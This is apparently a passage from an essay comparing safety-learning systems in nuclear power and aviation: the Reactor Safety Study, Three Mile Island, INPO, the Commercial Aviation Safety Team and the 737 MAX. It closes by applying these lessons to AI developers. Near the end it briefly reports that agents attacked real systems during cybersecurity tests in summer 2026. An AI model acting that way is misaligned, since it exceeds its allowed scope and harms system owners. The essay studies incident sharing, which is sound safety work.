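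All seven reviewers called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely, though von Hippel doubted in a footnote that it could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which made the estimates too pessimistic, but its treatment of failures with a common cause may have made them too optimistic. The reviewers were certain only that the team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty.

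That is a serious fault even if the central estimate is right. If the estimate is one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty factor of 5, a country with 100 reactors should expect a melt somewhere between once in 40 years and once in 1,000 years. With a factor of 50, the range is once in four years to once in 10,000 years. A government might reasonably accept any rate in the first range, but it could hardly accept one melt every four years.

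Industry analysts accepted most of this. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the consulting firm Science Applications agreed that the error ranges were too small by a factor of 13, but argued that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. So supporters and critics of nuclear power could agree on how to estimate the hazard, and agree that the existing estimate was much too precise, but still disagree about how large the hazard was.

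The NRC accepted the review on 18 January 1979. Its chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and said they no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. They still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use it to compare types of accident, but could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

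Journalists mostly missed this distinction. Science News' headline, *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979), applied to the whole study, and The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* described the decision as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear power. The NRC later had to explain that it had not withdrawn its support for the study as a whole. It was partly to blame for the confusion because it had promoted the summary's comparisons in a 1975 press release.

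### What Three Mile Island changed

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Water escaped for more than two hours.

Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling system. The level stayed high even though the reactor was losing water, because the leak was through a valve stuck open at the top of that tank. Fearing that the system would fill up completely, the operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the top of the core overheated and broke apart. A presidential commission under the mathematician John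 Kemeny wrote in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

The Three Mile Island accident combined a small leak with human error, a combination Rasmussen's team had identified. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules gave too little weight to both. The Kemeny Commission found that American plants had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, and that the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities implied an accident like this should have been expected in that time.

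The accident therefore gave the study's detailed analysis more credibility, but it did little to support its estimate of deaths. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling system. One accident that released so little could neither confirm nor refute a claim about rare disasters. The NRC kept the method and in 1989 published a draft successor covering five plants. It had accepted that the review of the 1975 study was inadequate, and this time it commissioned a peer review of the draft.

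An accident can settle some arguments about risk that a calculation cannot. Suppose a critic of the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years thinks the true rate is one in 400. Over 400 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt is 2% if the estimate is right and 63% if the critic is right, a likelihood ratio of about 32. Someone who had given the critic a 10% chance of being right should raise that to 78% if a melt occurs in that time. But the commission estimated that the damage at Three Mile Island cost at least $1 billion, and the industry had already had a warning that cost almost nothing.

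### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also misread the rising water level and interfered with the emergency pumps. They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and because the reactor was at only 9% power, nothing serious happened. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later wrote an account titled *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The title places the fault in the training, and the Kemeny Commission partly agreed, finding that training had left the operators at Three Mile Island unprepared.

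Several people recognised that Davis-Besse was a precursor event. The table draws on the Kemeny findings and, for the first row, on Devanney's *A Little Background*.

| Date | Who raised the alarm | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1977 | Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | The department in charge of operator training replied that the operators had done the right thing |
| January 1978 | An NRC official | The NRC did not notify other plants |
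| February 1978 | Bert Dunn, head of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox | His warning "fell between the cracks" |
| April 1978 | An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility | Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never told its customers |

Dunn's memo gave the most explicit warning. He wrote that if the same event had happened at full power, it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the core would have been uncovered. The Kemeny Commission concluded that his warning could have prevented the accident if anyone had acted on it. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before March 1979, and the company had not told its customers.

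These experts already accepted that the hazard was real. The difficulty was getting the information to the operators who needed it, and a letter to Three Mile Island might not have been enough. The plant gave reports from elsewhere to analysts with no nuclear background, who sometimes took months to pass them on. Its training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff similarly traced an alert to one of their own tests and let the test continue.

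### One report's path to a recommendation

In December 1979 the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit organisation in Atlanta. American plants were sending the NRC thousands of event reports a year, about 4,900 in 1981 compared with 900 in 1973. As the NRC acknowledged, it was expensive for a single utility to screen them all, so INPO did it for everyone. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) explains the procedure. A stuck valve like the one at Davis-Besse would have passed through it in six steps:

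1. The plant reports the event to the NRC and mails a copy to INPO at the same time. It also posts a note on Nuclear Notepad, a computer network that links the utilities.
2. An INPO engineer checks the event against a list of criteria. One asks whether it could have been a greater threat under different conditions, and a stuck valve at 9% power clearly could. Another covers errors that come from a fundamental misunderstanding of the plant. If the engineer rejects a report, a second reviewer has to agree before INPO files it away.
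3. INPO alerts all the utilities with a short Significant Event Report.
4. Analysts work with the plant and the reactor's manufacturer to find the underlying problem and practical remedies. In major cases they visit the plant for two to five days.
5. INPO sends out a Significant Operating Experience Report with its recommendations. Red means that utilities should look at it immediately, yellow promptly and green in the normal course of work.
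6. Each utility decides how the advice applies to its own plant and changes its equipment, procedures or training. INPO checks the response when it next evaluates the plant.

Only 3–4% of events, or 150 to 200 a year, reached the fourth step, which kept operators from being overwhelmed by trivial reports. The criteria also helped with disputes over evidence. Kelly's colleagues had dismissed the Davis-Besse event because it ended well, but an INPO reviewer had to consider how it might have ended at full power. The recommendations did not require anyone to agree on the annual probability of a core melt.

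The NRC already required plants to learn from operating experience at other plants. Taking part in INPO's system made it easier to comply, but the NRC still held each plant responsible for acting on the lessons. The system has also spread abroad. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) issues the same two kinds of report and expects its members to carry out the recommendations in the second kind, according to its *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*.

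### Why the companies took part

Rees explains the companies' motive in the title of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Before Three Mile Island, each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, they saw unsafe utilities as "a mutual internal threat", because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. By 2011, 26 utilities ran American reactors. If all were equally dangerous, 96% of each company's risk from such an accident came from other companies' plants. Each therefore had a strong interest in how the others behaved. But its own spending on safety reduced the shared risk only slightly, so it might have been tempted to join and do little.

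INPO's grades made that harder. A US government commission described them in 2011 while looking for ways to make oil drilling safer after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* says that about 20 inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, visited each plant every two years and graded it from 1 to 5. Once a year, according to the chapter, INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in private and revealed every grade. Any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. Executives sometimes lent staff to a struggling plant.

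The utilities' mutual insurer also used the grades to set premiums, charging more for badly rated plants. It required its members to belong to INPO or show equivalent supervision, and no utility had ever tried the alternative.

The NRC's authority mattered too. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO was not enough until the NRC stopped the plant from earning money. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections and meetings, but was not satisfied with the owner's response. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first report.

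Electric utilities in the 1980s also had little reason to keep safety lessons from one another, because most had local monopolies. The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted a similar body for oil companies but expected it to be harder to set up. Oil companies use more varied technology, worry about revealing secrets to competitors, and could face accusations of breaking competition law. AI developers are more like oil companies than utilities.

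### Results, lapses and the question of credit

American nuclear plants became safer. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became far less frequent and that radiation accident rates fell to about one-sixth of those in the 1980s. No plant had received INPO's lowest grade since the late 1980s, but the grades are weaker evidence than the shutdowns because INPO awards them itself and outsiders cannot check them.

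INPO shows its assessments only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers, and removes the plant's name before sharing lessons with the rest of the industry. In 1984 the NRC withheld 18 pages of INPO's evaluation reports in full from a freedom-of-information requester. People who live near a badly graded plant do not learn its grade. The Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchanges involve the same trade-off. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has argued that INPO and the NRC did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

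Davis-Besse itself had two more serious failures. In June 1985, several years after INPO's system began, an operator's error and equipment faults disabled both backup pumps that supplied water to the steam generators. The generators boiled dry in about 15 minutes, and cooling water again escaped through the relief valve. UCS (2005), the same advocacy group, cites an NRC estimate that the core could have been uncovered in 37 minutes if the operators had not fixed the faults.

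The failure in 2002 is harder to excuse. That March, workers at Davis-Besse found that boric acid, which plants add to the cooling water, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten a hole in the reactor's thick steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back water at very high pressure. The NRC had warned plants about this kind of corrosion in 1988, and inspectors had found cracked nozzles at other plants in 2001. NRC staff had wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February.

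In 1977, other plants never received the warning. By 2002, Davis-Besse's managers had been warned but had still left acid deposits on the reactor lid for years, and the NRC had accepted a delay in the inspection despite its legal power over the plant. A system for sharing lessons can't make a reluctant company stop production to look for damage.

It is also hard to know how much of the general improvement to credit to INPO, because Three Mile Island led to new NRC rules, better training and redesigned control rooms at about the same time. *Book Review*, a review of *Safe Enough?* by the NRC's historian Tom Wellock, favours another explanation, that safety improved "largely through better quantification of risk". This would give much of the credit to the method that Rasmussen's team pioneered. The two explanations overlap, since reports of real failures supply the data that fault trees need.

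Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare member plants with similar plants outside the system. They could instead compare how often a failure recurred after INPO issued a recommendation about it with the recurrence rate for failures INPO had not yet addressed. Outsiders would need INPO's confidential records to do this.

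## The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

American aviation began to share its failures only after a series of serious accidents, whereas the owners of American nuclear plants began after one. Robert Matthews, an analyst at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wrote in AeroSafety World (2007) that US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, which killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

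The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded that year, brought together the organisations that would have to meet the goal. They included Boeing and its rival Airbus, engine makers, airlines, the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, NASA and the FAA, which regulates the industry. Each sent officials senior enough to commit it to action. *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that government and industry groups had made more than a thousand safety recommendations during the 1990s, but the accident rate had barely changed. Officials attributed this to groups working separately on problems none of them could solve alone.

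### Which accidents come first

The members needed a single ranking of hazards, but the order depends on what one counts. The table gives GAO's figures for some types of fatal accident in US commercial aviation from 1988 to 1997. The first, third and fourth rows leave out small commuter aircraft.

| Type of accident | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots lost control | 19 | 530 |
| At the gate or on the ramp | 12 | 12 |
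| Approach and landing | 9 | 128 |
| Sound aircraft flown into the ground or water | 6 | 339 |
| Sabotage | 1 | 270 |

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team chose to start with the types of accident that killed the most people. Worldwide, flying into terrain came first, with 2,396 of the 7,484 airline deaths between 1987 and 1996, according to the team's overview. Loss of control came second, with 2,221. Since the goal was a lower rate of fatal accidents, the team could have made quick progress by starting instead with accidents at the gate, such as a propeller striking a worker. These killed only one person each, but they were more common than any other type except loss of control and, when small commuter aircraft are counted, flying into terrain.

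The team later weighted its statistics by severity. Each crash is counted by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as half a planeload. By this measure, the 65 accidents in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) add up to 13.9 planeloads.

### From an accident to a shared plan

Matthews describes a procedure with six steps:

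1. The team collects every accident in a fixed period that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, and assigns each to one type.
2. For each type, a joint group of specialists takes well-documented cases and writes out the sequence of events. It lists everything that people or equipment did wrong or failed to do, including problems that the official investigators had not mentioned.
3. The group proposes remedies for each problem and scores how well each would prevent such accidents.
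4. A second group judges whether each remedy is feasible. It considers the technology, cost, fit with normal operations, time, need for new regulations and public acceptance.
5. The full team adopts the best remedies in a plan that states who will do what, by when and at what cost. Members join voluntarily, but once they agree on a measure, all of them are expected to support it.
6. A permanent group of analysts tracks the work and estimates how much risk it has removed.

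The scores can help settle an argument over which remedy to put first. Suppose two past crashes each killed everyone on board and a third crash killed a fifth of those on board. A new instrument would have had a 90% chance of preventing the first crash and no effect on the others, so it scores 0.9. Better training would have had a 30% chance of preventing each of the three, so it scores 0.3 × (1 + 1 + 0.2), or 0.66. But if airlines can fit the instrument to only half the fleet, its score drops to 0.45 and training ranks first. A manufacturer and a union that prefer different remedies can then see whether they disagree about the instrument's effect or about how many aircraft will carry it.

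GAO judged the process reasonable and found that it had enabled the FAA and industry to reach consensus. But the team had started with problems that already had widely supported remedies. Work on loss of control, the largest cause of fatal accidents in the United States, did not begin until September 1999.

Poor records made it harder to agree on a safety goal for private flying, which had its own committee. Most small aircraft carried no flight data recorder, and the FAA estimated the hours they flew from a voluntary survey. Representatives of private pilots and small-aircraft makers rejected the 80% goal, partly because they distrusted those estimates and partly because they feared more regulation. Their committee chose a target of 350 fatal accidents for 2007, compared with the 354 that occurred in 1999.

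### Flying a sound aircraft into the ground

In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. Airliners had carried a ground warning system since 1974, but it relied mainly on the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it could sound too late when a mountain lay ahead. A newer system compared the aircraft's GPS position with a stored terrain map and could warn the crew much earlier.

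The joint group on this type of accident began work in autumn 1997. It analysed ten crashes from several countries, identified 106 possible remedies and checked its results against earlier studies. The second group reduced these remedies to eight projects. The new warning system had the highest priority. The CFIT Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Terrain Avoidance Warning System (TAWS)* (1999) called for installing it on the entire US airline fleet. The FAA had to certify the equipment, manufacturers had to build it in, and airlines had to train their pilots to respond.

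The FAA made the system compulsory in March 2000, with a final deadline five years later. *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006) reported that no US-registered aircraft equipped with it had yet flown into terrain. But in August 2013, a UPS cargo aircraft that carried the system hit a hillside short of the runway in Birmingham, Alabama, and both pilots died.

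The team deserves only part of the credit for this remedy. The country's independent accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), had recommended it in 1996, before the team existed. Airlines had also equipped about 4,000 aircraft by the end of 1999, before the FAA issued its rule. The team contributed by getting everyone to put the same remedy first and to divide up the work. The rule then covered any airline that would have preferred to wait.

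### How much safer, and why

The risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), which does not give the underlying rates. Other measures of roughly the same decade show smaller falls. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported a drop of about 65% in the fatal accident rate, but the rates it quoted, from one accident in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million, imply a fall of between 55% and 60%. The government's official three-year average was 0.023 in 2007, missing its target of 0.010, according to a White House assessment, *Detailed Information on the FAA Aviation Safety Assessment*. If 0.010 represented the full 80% cut, the actual cut was 54%.

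The choice of measure is probably the main reason for the gap. In 2007 a mechanic fell to his death while closing the door of a parked Boeing 737 in Mississippi. His death counts as much in an accident rate as a crash that kills 200 people, but it barely changes a measure of passengers' risk. From 2008 the FAA replaced the accident rate with deaths per 100 million people on board. The new measure better reflects passengers' risk, but the agency adopted it just after missing its target on the old one.

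Matthews gives a fourth figure, which is calculated rather than observed. The team's analysts estimated that its measures would have removed 73% of the risk in past accidents.

Luck also matters when accidents are this rare. With about 12 million flights a year, the official 2007 rate works out to about eight fatal accidents in three years, and the target to three or four. The starting period was unusually bad, so some improvement was likely anyway. The endpoint was also fortunate, because it came before a crash near Buffalo, New York, that killed 50 people in February 2009.

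Worldwide, the chance of dying on a flight fell from one in 1.3 million boardings in 1988–97 to one in 2.7 million in the following decade, according to MIT News. If American risk would have halved anyway, an 83% reduction required a further cut of about two-thirds. That calculation does not isolate the team's effect, because American airlines were also buying newer aircraft and following new rules, and the FAA credits both alongside the team. The rest of the world is also an imperfect comparison, because other countries adopted some of the team's measures, and China alone committed to 27 of them.

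### From wreckage to flight data

As crashes became rarer, the team had fewer to analyse, and airlines began to look for hazards in flights that had ended safely. US Airways copied data from its flight recorders and found that many of its aircraft were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too fast and too steeply. The FAA changed the approach procedure there before anyone crashed.

With such data, airlines can also tell much sooner whether a remedy works. Suppose one bad approach in 100,000 ends in a crash, and an airline makes 10,000 bad approaches a year. It would have a crash about once every ten years, but it could tell within months whether a new procedure had halved the number of bad approaches.

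The team created a national system that pools flight data with voluntary reports from pilots, mechanics, controllers and others. By 2018 the operators contributing to it accounted for 99% of US airline operations, and the FAA reported that the team had based its latest 22 safety measures on the system's data. One of these measures addressed false alarms from the terrain warning, an earlier success. Pilots were reporting that the warning sometimes sounded when they were in no danger, which made them less likely to heed it. Analysts identified what triggered the false alarms, and reports of them declined.

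Companies and their staff would not hand over such evidence if it could be used to punish them. The FAA therefore generally does not penalise people for honest mistakes they report. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway, reported it and explained that only the taxiway lights had been working. Investigators traced the fault to a flooded electrical box. Despite this protection, GAO found in 2010 that fear of sanctions and the cost of equipment kept some airlines, especially smaller ones, from taking part.

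Federal law also lets the FAA withhold safety information submitted voluntarily from the public. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposed indefinite secrecy for data that companies share with a new body now overseeing the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Passengers could not check whether a particular company had adopted a recommended safety measure, because the protection would cover that information. It would not cover crimes, falsified records or reckless conduct.

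Collecting warnings does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Travel Radar reported that the NTSB found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near that airport between 2021 and 2024.

### The 737 MAX

The team's method depends on past events, which a new design does not have. GAO warned in 2000 that the causes of past accidents might not predict future ones. Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had a new automatic function called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

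Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, as they would to a familiar fault in the same controls. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms a failed sensor would set off at the same time. US House investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the outcome catastrophic, a result Boeing did not give the FAA.

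Airlines knew even less, because Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds, and the company admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived them. Boeing also discovered in 2017 that the alert for when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, but it did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the first crash.

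That crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. The day before, another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft by switching off the motor that moved the tail surface. Their entry in the maintenance log left out much of what had happened, so the next crew never learned of the incident or how the earlier crew had saved the aircraft.

Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November telling pilots how to respond, but did not name MCAS or describe it to airlines until four days later. In December the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the estimate became public only a year later. Until then, airlines and pilots knew that the hazard existed and what the regulator wanted them to do, but not how large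 the regulator thought it was.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people. The pilots had switched off the motor, as the bulletin advised, but were flying too fast to move the tail surface by hand. Sharing the procedure was not enough, because it assumed conditions that the crew did not have. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March and the United States did so on 13 March. Neither crash affected the American safety statistics, since both happened abroad to foreign airlines.

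### What the method requires

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team could rank hazards because it had comparable events, good records, independent investigators and common definitions. By late 2026 AI developers had good records and parts of the other three.

AI developers' records are in some ways better than aviation's. Companies can store everything an AI agent writes and does, and researchers can restart a model from a point just before it misbehaved, whereas crash investigators cannot rerun a flight. But each developer holds its own records, and a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted as it did.

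The incidents of summer 2026 were similar enough to compare, since all involved agents attacking real systems during cybersecurity tests. But there were too few to rank the hazards, and a ranking based on them would omit any hazard that had not yet caused an incident. Models also change within months, while an airliner design stays in service for decades. Lessons from one model may be out of date before a joint group could complete the team's six steps.

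The evaluator METR comes closest to an independent investigator, but it sees only what companies agree to show it, whereas the NTSB can demand evidence by law. AI developers also lack the legal protection that airlines have for shared safety data.

Definitions are the easiest of the four to fix. The two international scientific panels still define loss of control differently. Developers could agree on categories and a measure of severity before they had enough incidents to fill the categories. The aviation team assigned each accident to a type before it began to debate remedies.
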